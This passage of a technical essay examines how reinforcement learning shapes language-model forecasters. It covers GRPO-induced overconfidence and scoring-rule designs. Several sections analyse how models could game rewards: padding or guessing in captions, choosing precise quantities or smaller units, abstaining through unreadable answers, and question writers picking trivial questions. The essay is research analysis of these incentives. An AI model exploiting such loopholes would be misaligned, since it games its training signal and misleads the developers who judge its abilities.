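Since then, several groups have trained models directly on the outcomes of events. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that calibration is still a problem. In the training experiments below, the fault researchers describe most often is overconfidence.

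### Training on prediction-market questions

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* used 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. For each question, the researchers picked a random date while the market was open, gave the model headlines from before that date and asked for a probability. The model saw each question only once, because it learned the outcomes when questions were repeated. A second set of experiments added 100,000 automatically generated questions.

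The reward was the negative Brier score. The researchers tested the 14-billion-parameter model on 1,265 later questions. The trained versions in the table used the larger set of questions.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained with GRPO, without the division by the standard deviation | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| Trained with ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
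| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

ReMax is another training algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Training improved both accuracy and calibration, although the market still did much better. Calibration error has no direction, so we can't tell from it whether the forecasts were too cautious or too extreme.

The share of extreme forecasts is a better indication of whether training made the model bolder or more timid. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, and many were exactly 0 or 1. On whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press appearance, the model reasoned that the chance was "almost zero" and then answered 0.000. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, only 7.9% of forecasts were that extreme. The share was 13.1% in a run on the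 larger set, with penalties for gibberish and missing explanations.

The model saw only headlines, while traders could use everything they knew. A model with less evidence should make fewer extreme forecasts, so those lower shares don't necessarily mean the model was timid. The market's Brier score of 0.151 suggests that its bolder forecasts were often justified, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster's expected score is the average of p(1 − p), which falls as forecasts move toward 0 or 1.

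The treatment of unreadable answers could also have encouraged caution. In the evaluation, an unreadable answer got a loss of 0.25, the same as a forecast of 50%. If training had used this rule, the model could have abstained by giving an unreadable answer. A model that reports the true probability p would gain nothing by abstaining, because its expected loss, p(1 − p), is never more than 0.25. But a model that says 95% when the true probability is 60% has an expected loss of 0.36, so it would do better to abstain. During training, the researchers used a loss of 1 for unreadable answers, which removes this incentive.

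### Why GRPO makes forecasts too extreme

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) attributes the drift towards 0% and 100% to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In mathematics, the same answer to the same problem always earns the same reward, but the reward for a forecast depends on whether the event happens. The standard deviation therefore depends on the outcome too.

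Let p be the true probability of the event. For a given forecast, let r₁ be its reward if the event happens and r₀ its reward if it doesn't. The group's average rewards in the two cases are μ₁ and μ₀, and the standard deviations are σ₁ and σ₀. The forecast's average advantage should be

p × (r₁ − μ₁) + (1 − p) × (r₀ − μ₀)

but with the division it is approximately

p × (r₁ − μ₁) / σ₁ + (1 − p) × (r₀ − μ₀) / σ₀

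Suppose the true probability is 70%, and half the forecasts in a group are 60% and the other half are 80%. Both are off by ten percentage points, so neither should get an advantage. The 80% forecast's Brier score is better by 0.12 if the event happens and worse by 0.28 if it doesn't. The expected gain and loss are equal, since 0.7 × 0.12 and 0.3 × 0.28 are both 0.084.

The division removes this balance by turning both gaps into +1 for the better forecast and −1 for the worse one. The bolder forecast is better 70% of the time, so its average advantage is 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4. The table shows the same calculation for other pairs.

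| Forecasts in the group | Average advantage of the higher one, with division | Without division |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | +0.4 | +0.015 |
| 60% and 80% | +0.4 | 0 |
| 80% and 99% | +0.4 | −0.037 |

Without the division, training raises forecasts below 70% and lowers those above it, but with the division the upward push never weakens. The same loss of scale kept the size of the penalty from affecting abstention training, but here it changes which forecast the model learns.

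*ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) extends the analysis to other proper scores and to questions with several outcomes. In a large group, the division trains the model toward distorted probabilities. These are the true probabilities, each divided by the standard deviation of the rewards under that outcome, then rescaled to add up to 1.

For a yes-or-no question where the model's forecasts lie close together, this gives a simple rule under both the Brier and the logarithmic score:

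odds that training aims at = true odds × odds the model currently states

The odds are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If the true probability is 70% and the model forecasts 50%, training correctly pushes the forecast toward 70%. But once the forecast reaches 70%, training pushes it toward 84%, and once it reaches 90%, training pushes it toward 95%. The forecast keeps moving until it reaches the most extreme value the model can output. The only exception is when the true probability is exactly 50%, where training doesn't push the forecast either way.

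The distortion can also make training undercorrect a forecast at first. If the true probability is 70% but the model's forecast is 30%, training initially pushes the forecast only toward 50%. Ye and colleagues prove that, depending on the rewards, the division can sharpen a forecast, flatten it or move probability from one outcome to another.

### Testing the explanation

Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own probability of a "yes". Their simple model only had to learn what probability, from 1% to 99%, to give for each category. With the division, it gave 99% for every category whose true probability was above 50% and 1% for every category below. Its calibration error was 0.24, about what such answers would produce if the true probabilities were spread evenly. Without the division, the error was 0.002.

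They then trained Qwen3-4B on results from real biological experiments. The model had to estimate the probability that disturbing one gene would strongly affect a particular pattern of gene activity in a cell. The reward was the logarithmic score.

| Gene experiment | Calibration error | Chance that a positive case gets a higher forecast than a negative one | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with division | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
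| GRPO without division | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |

PPO and RLOO, which also don't divide, gave almost the same results as GRPO without the division. A developer who looked only at accuracy, which here measures only whether a forecast was on the right side of 50%, would have missed the overconfidence.

### An agent that finds its own evidence

A model that also does the research may forecast near the base rate because it missed available evidence, which Ye and colleagues call an information gap. It may also have found the evidence and failed to use it properly, which they call a reporting gap. Only a reporting gap can result from the model shading its forecast.

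AlphaBet trains GLM-4.5-Air to search a dated news archive, read articles, run calculations and give a probability for every possible outcome. The model forecasts the same event on several dates and receives a Brier reward for each forecast. Training used 1,028 Polymarket events, and the main test used 230 later ones. Accuracy on the test rose from 41.6% to 50.5%, and the Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626. This score is the sum of squared errors across all outcomes, so it ranges from 0 (best) to 2. Giving every outcome the same probability would score 0.771.

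To separate the two gaps, Ye and colleagues saved the articles the model found before training and those it found after. Both versions of the model then made forecasts from each collection and from the question alone.

| Version making the forecast | No articles | Articles found before training | Articles found after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
| After training | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.628 |

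Better articles improved the score by about 0.015, while better use of the same articles improved it by about 0.06. Training therefore mainly closed the reporting gap.

The first column also suggests that the untrained model was too bold. Without articles, it scored slightly worse than a forecaster who gives every outcome the same probability, so it would have improved its Brier score by moving its forecasts part of the way towards equal probabilities. After training, it scored slightly better than equal probabilities would.

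Training can also create an information gap if it leads a model to stop searching early. The model's forecast can then be honest but tell the reader little. Ye and colleagues reproduced OpenForecaster, an earlier method that trains a model on articles someone else has selected. When this model later had to search for itself, it used its tools 8.3 times per forecast, compared with 12.4 for the untrained model. Its Brier score on the main test was 0.765, worse than before training. This may be partly because the model names only one outcome, so the evaluation had to spread the remaining probability evenly over the others.

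Ye and colleagues also trained versions that differed only in whether GRPO divided by the standard deviation.

| Reward used in training | Brier score with division | Brier score without division |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.763 | 0.673 |
| Logarithmic | 0.779 | 0.687 |

The division made no significant difference to how often the model's top choice was right. But with both the division and the logarithmic reward, the model's probabilities scored worse than if it had given every option the same probability. Ye and colleagues found higher confidence and worse calibration in both versions with the division, which they call "excessive sharpening". AlphaBet's prompt warns against both overconfidence and "reflexive hedging", so a warning alone evidently wasn't enough to prevent overconfidence.

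Some of the gap in the first row comes from unusable answers, each of which received the worst possible score of 2. The model trained with the Brier reward and the division gave 121 of them out of 3,188, while the version without the division gave three. Leaving them out, the scores are about 0.71 and 0.67, respectively. In the second row, both versions gave few unusable answers, so nearly all of the gap comes from the forecasts.

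### Questions about tomorrow

*FutureWorld*, from April 2026, uses questions that should resolve within a day. Every evening, the system collects possible questions from 72 websites, filters them and keeps 500. The model searches the web before giving its probabilities, and receives a Brier reward the next evening.

The researchers trained three small models for eight days, then tested each day's version on the same 500 questions. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved over the eight days. But a lower calibration error could mean that the models had become either less timid or less overconfident.

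The improvement may be compatible with the results on overconfidence, even though the researchers used GRPO. If they kept GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards, eight days may have been too short for the drift towards overconfidence to become harmful. Under the odds formula, a model that starts near 50% first moves towards the right probability and overshoots only later. A longer run would show whether the improvement lasts.

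### Bots against professional forecasters

Metaculus, a forecasting site, runs tournaments called FutureEval in which AI systems and professional forecasters answer the same questions. On a yes-or-no question, the head-to-head score is

100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / professionals' probability for it)

In the second quarter of 2025, the team of the ten best bots averaged a score of −20.03, which corresponds to giving the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the average had risen to −0.26, too close to zero to show that either team was better.

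This is a large change since the early systems, but the score penalizes both caution and overconfidence, so we can't tell from it which of them the bots have reduced. Many of the bots also rely on general-purpose models, with extra software for searching and combining forecasts, so their results don't isolate the effect of training on event outcomes.

People who build these bots seem to worry about overconfidence. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, most winners combine several forecasts, recalibrate the result and keep it between a minimum and a maximum. These limits deliberately make extreme forecasts less confident, but they can prevent larger losses. On the logarithmic scale above, forecasting 99% when the true probability is 99.9% loses an average of about 0.7 points, while forecasting 99.9% when the true probability is 97% loses about 7.

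Metaculus also encourages a kind of caution by telling its own bots, in their prompt, that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo. That is reasonable advice for these questions, since 67% of the yes-or-no questions in the spring 2026 tournament resolved as "no", close to the site's usual rate of roughly 70%. Leaning towards "no" is timid only if the model gives too little weight to specific evidence for "yes".

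### Who chooses the questions

When most questions have the same answer, a forecaster can score well without learning much about individual events. The table compares a forecaster who always says 50% with one who knows only the overall share of events that happen (the base rate). The last column shows how much the second forecaster improves on the first, as a share of the improvement that perfect foresight would give.

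| Share of events that happen | Brier score for always saying 50% | Brier score for always giving the base rate | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0% |
| 33% | 0.25 | 0.22 | 12% |
| 10% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 64% |
| 2.4% | 0.25 | 0.02 | 91% |

The last row resembles a large part of Polymarket. *Polymarket's longshots are underpriced, not overpriced* (The Stochastic Parrot, 2026), an automated analysis, looked at 1,493 of the site's busiest markets a week before they closed. In 1,024 of them, the price implied a chance below 10%, and 2.4% of those events happened. A model that answered 2.4% every time would look accurate and well calibrated on those markets, even if it ignored all the news.

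A Brier reward still favors using evidence about individual events, but a model can get most of the reward by learning the base rate. A thousand such questions also contain only about 24 events that could teach it what makes an unlikely outcome happen. Lee and colleagues argue more broadly that forecasting rewards are easier to earn without proper reasoning than rewards for other tasks, which can hinder real improvement.

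Lopsided questions can also make overconfidence worse. By the odds formula, when the true probability and the model's forecast are both 2.4%, GRPO with the division pushes the forecast toward about 0.06%. That error raises the expected Brier loss by less than 0.001, so the score barely penalizes it. Training on mostly unlikely events can therefore teach a model to stay near the base rate or to round small chances down to zero, depending on the algorithm.

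The way researchers collect questions can shift the base rate too. If they keep only questions that have already resolved, "yes" answers will be too common, because a question about whether something will happen before December can resolve in June only if it happens. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* avoids this in its test set by including only questions originally due to close by the time the researchers collected them. A model trained without that restriction could learn to give probabilities that are slightly too high.

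In *FutureWorld*, the system discarded about 36% of the questions because it couldn't find an outcome at the scheduled time. Some were about events that had been postponed or canceled. If most of those would have counted as "no", discarding them would also make events look more likely than they are.

The gene experiments had a different selection effect. Bereket and Leskovec used equal numbers of positive and negative cases, so the base rate was 50%. If strong effects are rarer in a laboratory's own experiments, a model calibrated on the balanced set would overestimate how often they occur.

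GRPO compares only forecasts for the same question, so easy questions don't directly push a model towards timid forecasts. But if the same model also wrote the questions and got more reward when its forecasts scored well, it could choose events that were almost certain, just as a model writing a biography can choose its safest facts.

Question selection also complicates comparisons with people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI systems with people who have exceptional forecasting records. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, some of these people object that the benchmark's design makes an early AI win more likely for reasons unrelated to forecasting skill. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the result.

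Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considers AI forecasters equal to or better than the best people on traditional questions, but asks how well this carries over to other kinds, such as conditional forecasts. An example is how a Democratic election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Only one election result can happen, so nobody can observe what would have followed the other. If the Democrats win, a reward based on outcomes can score the predicted probability of a crash, but it can't directly check the claimed effect of the victory.

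## Rewards that pay for informative claims

A proper score encourages a model to state its confidence honestly, but a model that chooses its own claims still gets a higher reward for safe ones unless the reward also depends on the claims' content. The simplest additions to the reward have known weaknesses. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues rewarded each supported claim, which encouraged padding. The penalty in *ClaimDiff-RL* counts hedging phrases, so it misses vague claims that contain none. Other designs measure information more directly, but researchers have used only some of them to train language models.

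| What the reward pays for | Where people have used it |
|---|---|
| Beating a reference forecast | Testing forecasters, and training models to reason about the next word |
| A narrow range that contains the truth | Testing language models |
| An ambitious target that the speaker then meets | Soviet enterprises in the 1970s |
| Effort or precision | Mostly theory, with one related training experiment |
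| What a reader can do with the answer | Training models to write captions and paragraphs |
| Good answers to assigned questions | Training forecasters |
| Problems that are neither trivial nor hopeless | Training models on mathematics and code |

### Beating a baseline

Suppose a second forecaster, the baseline, also gives a probability for each claim the model makes. The reward is then

ln(model's probability for what happened) − ln(baseline's probability for what happened)

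If the model correctly assigns a claim a probability of 99.9% and the baseline assigns it 99%, the expected reward is only 0.007. The expected reward rises to 0.38 if the model correctly assigns 60% and the baseline assigns 20%, even though such claims turn out false 40% of the time. A truism gets no reward, because the model and the baseline both assign it 100%.

In the bridge example, suppose the baseline knows only that the collapse happened on some day in the twentieth century.

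| Claim | Model's confidence | Expected binary reward | Expected reward over the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| "7 November 1940" | 60% | 0.60 | 5.6 |
| "1940" | 90% | 0.90 | 3.8 |
| "In the twentieth century" | 100% | 1.00 | 0 |

The order is reversed, so the exact date now earns the most. But the reward still allows for vagueness when the model's evidence is weak. If the model were less than about 43% sure of the date, it would earn more by giving only the year.

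*Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, uses the Brier score similarly. Its Alpha Score is the market price's Brier score minus the agent's, so an agent that copies the market gets zero. An honest agent's expected Alpha Score is the squared gap between its probability and the market's. That is 0.16 for the claim with an agent probability of 60% and a market price of 20%, and less than 0.0001 for the one with 99.9% and 99%.

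*AIA Forecaster* (2025) shows why a model's raw score should be compared with the market's. On one set of prediction-market questions, the best language-model forecaster in an earlier study had a Brier score of 0.109 (lower is better). The market price, which was in the model's prompt, scored 0.096, so the model would have done better by repeating it. The AIA system scored 0.075 on the same questions, 0.021 better than the market.

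Subtracting a baseline makes no difference to GRPO when every answer in a group addresses the same question, because each answer loses the same amount and subtracting the group's mean cancels it out. For example, *RLP* (2025) trains a model to write a short thought before predicting the next word of a text, and rewards the thought for improving the prediction. The baseline shows whether thinking helped, but it doesn't change which thoughts training favors. The baseline would matter if the model chose its own claims, because "1940" and "the twentieth century" have different baselines.

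A weak baseline gives a model a new way to earn reward without saying anything useful. If the baseline gives 50% to a claim that everyone knows is 99% likely, stating that claim earns 0.64, more than the claim to which the model gives 60% and the baseline 20%. A model that can choose its claims will therefore learn to make them where the baseline is wrong. *FinBench* (2026), which tests forecasts of financial returns, compares models with several simple baselines, including a coin flip and the recent base rate. If events happen 10% of the time, a forecaster compared with a coin flip can expect to earn 0.37 per question just by giving the base rate.

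A very strong baseline, by contrast, leaves no reward for explaining something that the baseline already predicts but the reader doesn't know. The best baseline therefore roughly matches the intended reader's knowledge, which is hard to achieve for a model with many kinds of readers. Someone has to decide what counts as already known, which is the arbitrary element that Popper warned about.

The timid choice under this reward is to copy the baseline, which always earns zero. A well-calibrated model's expected reward is never below zero, but an overconfident model's can be. For example, if the baseline probability is 20%, the model's is 60% and the true probability is 30%, the model loses 0.16 on average. Until training corrects its overconfidence, the model would do better by copying the baseline.

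### Scoring a range

For numerical claims, statisticians have a score that penalizes a range for its width and for missing the truth. Robert Winkler proposed it in 1972. For a range that should contain the truth with probability 1 − α,

penalty = width + (2/α) × distance from the range to the true value

The distance is zero if the range contains the truth. For a 90% range, α is 0.1, so each unit of distance lowers the reward by 20. The table applies this to the revenue example, where the model's belief is a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 10.

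| Range | Width | Expected penalty for misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ± 5 | 10 | 79 | 89 |
| 100 ± 10 | 20 | 33 | 53 |
| 100 ± 16.4 (the honest 90% range) | 33 | 8 | 41 |
| 100 ± 20 | 40 | 3 | 43 |
| 100 ± 30 | 60 | 0.2 | 60 |

Raising the upper limit by one unit always adds 1 to the penalty, but it subtracts 20 whenever the truth lies above the limit. Widening therefore lowers the expected penalty only while the chance of exceeding the limit is more than 5%. The same holds for the lower limit, so the best range leaves out 5% on each side. "Above 50" has no upper limit, so its penalty is infinite.

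*QuantSightBench* (2026) uses this score to test language models because checking only how often ranges contain the truth would give full marks to a range from minus infinity to infinity. *FinBench* uses it for 80% ranges and calls the two faults it penalizes "cowardice" and "recklessness". *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) applies it to estimation questions and finds that the models' main fault was recklessness. All three use the score for evaluation, so they don't show what a model would learn if the score were its training reward.

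A model could game this reward if it also chose which quantity to estimate. The expected penalty for an honest range is about 4.1 times the standard deviation, so the reward would favor quantities the model can estimate precisely, or ones with small numbers. Stating revenue in billions instead of millions would cut the penalty by a factor of 1,000. *QuantSightBench* and *LLMs are Overconfident* take the logarithm of all the figures first, so the penalty depends on the ratio between the range's limits and not on the unit. A model could still avoid any penalty by choosing to estimate the number of days in a week. Subtracting the penalty for a baseline's range could remove that advantage, because the baseline's penalty would also be close to zero for such a question.

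### Letting the speaker set the target

Soviet planners faced a similar problem with factory managers. A manager whose bonus depended on meeting a production target had a reason to understate what the factory could produce, because that led to an easier target. A reform that began in 1971 let managers choose their own targets and paid them more for ambitious ones. Weitzman (1976) analyzed this scheme in *The new Soviet incentive model*.

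The planners first propose a tentative target and bonus. The manager then chooses a target, which changes the planned bonus:

planned bonus = tentative bonus + β × (chosen target − tentative target)

At the end of the period, the final bonus depends on output:

- If output is above the chosen target, the bonus rises by α for each extra unit.
- If output is below it, the bonus falls by γ for each missing unit.

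The scheme works if 0 < α < β < γ. A manager who knows exactly how much the factory will produce then earns the most by promising that amount. Each unit produced earns β if the manager promised it but only α if it exceeds the promise, and each promised unit that the factory fails to produce incurs a penalty of γ.

With uncertain output, raising the target by one unit gains β − α if the factory meets it and loses γ − β if it doesn't. The best target balances the two, which gives

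chance of meeting the target = (γ − β) / (γ − α)

The three coefficients therefore determine how cautious the target is. The table applies them to the revenue example, where the model chooses a figure and claims that revenue will reach it.

| α | β | γ | Chance of meeting the target | Best claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.3 | 25% | "At least 107" |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1.3 | 50% | "At least 100" |
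| 0.7 | 1 | 2.2 | 80% | "At least 92" |

With the coefficients in the second row, the average reward for claiming "at least 50" is about 13 lower than for claiming "at least 100". The interval score works the same way, with penalties that make a particular percentile the best choice for each limit.

Weitzman found that risk-averse managers choose lower targets than the formula implies. The scheme also leaves a problem he calls the ratchet, in which planners tend to base next year's targets on this year's output, so a factory that does noticeably well can expect a harder target later. Weitzman left this out of his formal model and thought it was too early to judge the scheme in practice. In the university slides *Lecture I*, Grigoriadis blames the ratchet for the scheme's failure but gives no data.

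Training that rewards each answer separately shouldn't create a ratchet, because a model gets no credit for making its later targets easier. The problem could return if developers rewarded an agent for its total over a long series of tasks and adjusted the targets along the way.

### Paying for effort and precision

A model can also make uninformative claims because it hasn't looked for evidence. All strictly proper scores reward honest forecasts, but they differ in how much they reward looking for evidence that would make those forecasts more precise.

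Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg study this with a biased coin in *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (2020). An expert must state the probability that tomorrow's flip will land heads, and can flip the coin today at a fixed cost per flip. After n flips of a coin with probability p of heads, the expert's uncertainty about p adds roughly p(1 − p)/n to the expected Brier loss. One more flip reduces this by about p(1 − p)/n², so the expert stops when that reduction equals the cost of a flip.

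If each flip takes a millionth of a point off the expert's reward, an expert rewarded by the Brier score flips a nearly fair coin about 500 times but a coin that lands heads 1% of the time only about 100 times. Under the logarithmic score, the expert would flip either coin about 700 times. The Brier score therefore gives a forecaster relatively little reason to find out whether an unlikely event has a probability of 1% or 2%. Neyman and colleagues summarize these differences in an "incentivization index", which measures the expected error of an expert who chooses the best number of flips. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), they also identify the scoring rule with the lowest index.

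In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020) reduce the forecaster's choice to whether to make an effort, and look for the rule, with scores between 0 and 1, under which effort raises the expected score the most. Suppose an event seems 50% likely beforehand, and research will move the forecaster's belief to either 60% or 40%. Research raises the expected score by 0.01 under a Brier reward, and by 0.10 under a rule that gives a score of 1 for being on the right side of 50%. If research moves the belief by d, the gain is d² under the Brier reward and d under the other rule, so the Brier reward is weakest when research reveals only a little.

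The best rule of this kind puts its dividing line at the prior expectation, which is 50% here. If an event has a base rate of 10%, the line is at 10%, and the forecaster must decide whether this case is more or less likely than usual. This directly discourages staying at the base rate. But the rule is only proper, not strictly proper, so it gives the forecaster no reason to report how strong the evidence is. Li and colleagues note that adding a small amount of a strictly proper score restores the strict incentive for honesty, though that incentive would also be small.

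They also consider reports that answer several questions at once, such as a student's review of a classmate's work. Suppose there are ten yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer, and effort reveals each answer with probability 10%. If the score is the average over all ten, effort raises the expected score from 0.50 to 0.55. If the student can instead choose one question to be scored on after doing the work, effort raises it to about 0.83, because the student will probably have found at least one answer.

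A language model writing a long answer might likewise search harder if developers scored only its best claim. But the other claims would go unchecked, so the model could fill the rest of the answer with guesses. *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (2022) studies intermediate rules, including threshold rules, which Li and colleagues describe as requiring several correct predictions instead of one.

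These results assume a forecaster who weighs effort against reward. Training creates this tradeoff only if extra searching or reasoning is penalized, so the theory doesn't directly predict what a language model will learn. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues ran the closest experiment in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026). They trained GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events, with a separate version for each of five strictly proper scores. They used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, and tested each version on 965 other questions.

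| Reward used in training | Brier score | Calibration error | Chance that an event that happened has a higher forecast than one that didn't | Average response length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8), which emphasizes low probabilities | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
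| Beta(8,8), which emphasizes probabilities near 50% | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |

The first four rewards gave similar accuracy. Beta(8,8) did worst, probably because only about 28% of the events happened, so many forecasts belong in a range where this score differs little between good and bad forecasts. Its model also wrote by far the longest responses, so longer reasoning didn't make the forecasts more precise. Turtel and colleagues ran each reward once for this comparison and repeated only the logarithmic and Brier runs, so the small differences may be due to chance. The models also received their evidence in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't test whether a reward can make a model search harder.

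### What a reader can do with the answer

Another way to measure information is to give the answer to a reader and see what the reader learns. Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *CapRL*, use this to train models that write image captions. A second language model, which can't see the image, reads the caption and answers multiple-choice questions about the picture. The reward is

number of questions the reader answers correctly / number of questions asked

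The reader can answer a question about the frisbee's color if the caption mentions a "red frisbee", but has to guess if it mentions only "a toy". The captioning model doesn't see the questions, so it has to include whatever a reader might need. Xing and colleagues keep a question only if a vision model answers it correctly with the image and incorrectly without it. Without this filter, an empty caption could earn reward for facts the reader could guess.

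In *CapRL++*, Yang, Xing and colleagues (2026) extended the method to video and compared it with rewards from models that judge captions directly. They started from a 3-billion-parameter model and measured how well a separate reader could answer questions from its captions, averaged over eleven tests.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 39.9 |
| Reward from a judge that favors short captions | 38.4 |
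| Reward from a judge that favors long captions | 42.5 |
| Reward from a reader's answers | 48.3 |

The last result matches that of an untrained model with 72 billion parameters. With the first judge, captions shrank until the model wrote only ":description". Yang and colleagues attribute this to the judge's training on short captions.

The evaluation in the table closely resembles the reader reward, which gives that method an advantage. But on a separate benchmark, its captions also became more informative without becoming less accurate. Coverage of the image's content rose from 59.3 to 73.7, and factuality rose from 79.3 to 80.5.

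For video, the extra detail came with more errors. On a test of how well captions describe objects, recall rose from 29.9% to 54.8%, while precision fell from 80.3% to 70.6%. Yang and colleagues note that longer captions have more room for mistakes, and that some apparent errors may be correct details missing from the reference captions.

The reward also encourages guessing. If a question has four options and the caption omits the detail, the reader is right about 25% of the time. Naming a detail that has a 40% chance of being right raises this to about 40%. The model therefore gets a higher reward on average by naming any detail it is more than about 25% sure of, and a false detail doesn't lower the reward if no question covers it. Hedging makes little difference, because a reader who must choose one option will pick "navy" whether the caption says "navy" or "possibly navy".

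A model can also earn reward by padding its captions, since a longer caption covers more possible questions. When Yang and colleagues trained on video without a length penalty, more than 30% of captions hit the maximum length. Their penalty, which starts at 2,048 tokens and reaches its full size at 3,072, limits the length of a caption but not the proportion of guesswork in it.

*VCap* (2026) rewards captions for coverage and factuality without asking a reader any questions. Its model scored 66.58 on a test of image questions, compared with 66.56 for CapRL and 64.65 before training. This suggests that the benefit comes from rewarding coverage, whether or not a reader is used to measure it.

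### A reader who gives probabilities

A reader who states probabilities can also make use of the answer's confidence. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, introduced a reward of this kind:

reward = ln(probability that the reader gives to the right answer)

For example, suppose a model writes a paragraph about the bridge, and a reader who otherwise knows only that it collapsed in the twentieth century uses the paragraph to forecast the date. If the paragraph gives only the century, the reader has to spread the forecast evenly over 36,525 days, and the reward is −10.5. If it gives the year with 90% confidence, the expected reward is −6.7. If it also says that 7 November is 60% likely, the expected reward rises to −3.7. Overstating the confidence would lower the expected reward.

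This reward penalizes both vagueness and false confidence, but only on points that the questions cover. If the reader only has to name the century, all three paragraphs earn the maximum. Whoever writes the questions therefore decides which details are worth including.

*BOW* (2025) gives the general reason why such a reward favors information. There, a scorer predicts the next word of a text from the model's reasoning alone. If the scorer's probabilities are accurate, maximizing their average logarithm is equivalent to maximizing the mutual information between the reasoning and the word, which measures how much the reasoning reveals about the word. The forecast made without any reasoning then acts as a baseline.

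Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on trivia questions in two stages. They first had the model write many paragraphs on a topic and had another model summarize them into one, with the confidence of each claim based on how often it appeared. They trained Llama to imitate these summaries, then trained it on the reader's reward. They used a trained network as the reader because people would have been too slow and expensive.

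Forecasts based on the new model's paragraphs were much better calibrated than those based on paragraphs from a model trained only to include the right answer, and at least as accurate. This was also true when people made the forecasts. The training also carried over to biographies, which neither model had been trained to write.

In biographies, however, some of the improvement came from vagueness. After the first stage, the model already made a higher share of correct claims than the comparison model, which Band and colleagues attribute to a higher proportion of less "precise" claims. In one example, the fully trained model expresses uncertainty about whether the racing car designer Rory Byrne was born in Ireland or Scotland, but says it is "certain" that he had a profound impact on Formula 1 cars. The reader's reward can't have caused the vagueness already present after the first stage.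 But training asked about only one fact per paragraph, so it did little to discourage vague statements about anything else.

Later methods adjust the wording without using a reward from a reader. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) replaces doubtful claims with less specific ones, and finds a clear trade-off between factual accuracy and specificity. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) rewrites answers with hedging words that match a calibrated level of confidence. Both can make answers more honest, but neither rewards a model for finding more specific information.

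### Choosing the questions for the model

A simpler solution is to assign the question, as researchers do when they train forecasters, so that the model can't choose what to make claims about. The forecast date also has to be fixed, because a model that could wait until the day before an election would make safer forecasts than one that had to answer three months earlier. Ye and colleagues found that assigning several dates for each event consistently gave better results than assigning one.

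When a forecaster is assigned questions, someone still has to find ones worth asking. People can write some, but training needs thousands, so developers often have a language model write them. If developers rewarded that model whenever the forecaster did well, it would write trivial questions.

Self-play systems for mathematics and code avoid this by rewarding the question writer for a suitable level of difficulty. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model both proposes programming problems and solves them. If a share s of the attempts at a problem succeed, the proposer's reward is

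1 − s if s is above 0, and 0 otherwise

The proposer gets no reward for a problem if all of the solver's attempts succeed or all of them fail. With eight attempts per problem, the proposer's expected reward is highest for problems that the solver gets right about 26% of the time. *R-Zero* (2025) uses 1 − 2 × |s − ½| as its main reward, where s is the solver's success rate, so the reward is highest when s is 50%.

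The *Self-play Theorem Prover* (Dong and Ma, 2025) applies the same idea to mathematical conjectures. One part proposes statements, and another tries to prove them in a formal language so that a computer can check the proofs. The proposer trains on statements that the prover can barely prove. The system proved about twice as many statements from a standard collection as the best earlier method.

Difficulty is an imperfect measure of information. A long multiplication can be hard without being interesting, so a proposer can earn reward by making problems needlessly complicated. A proof checker at least guarantees that a proved conjecture is true, even if the proof was found by luck.

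Forecasting has no such guarantee. Forecasters will answer "Will this coin land heads?" correctly 50% of the time however good they become, so *R-Zero*'s formula would give the question the highest possible reward. Developers could exclude such questions by rewarding the question writer for how much a forecaster who has done research outperforms one who hasn't. Coin flips and trivial questions would then get no reward, because research doesn't help predict a coin flip and isn't needed to answer a trivial question.
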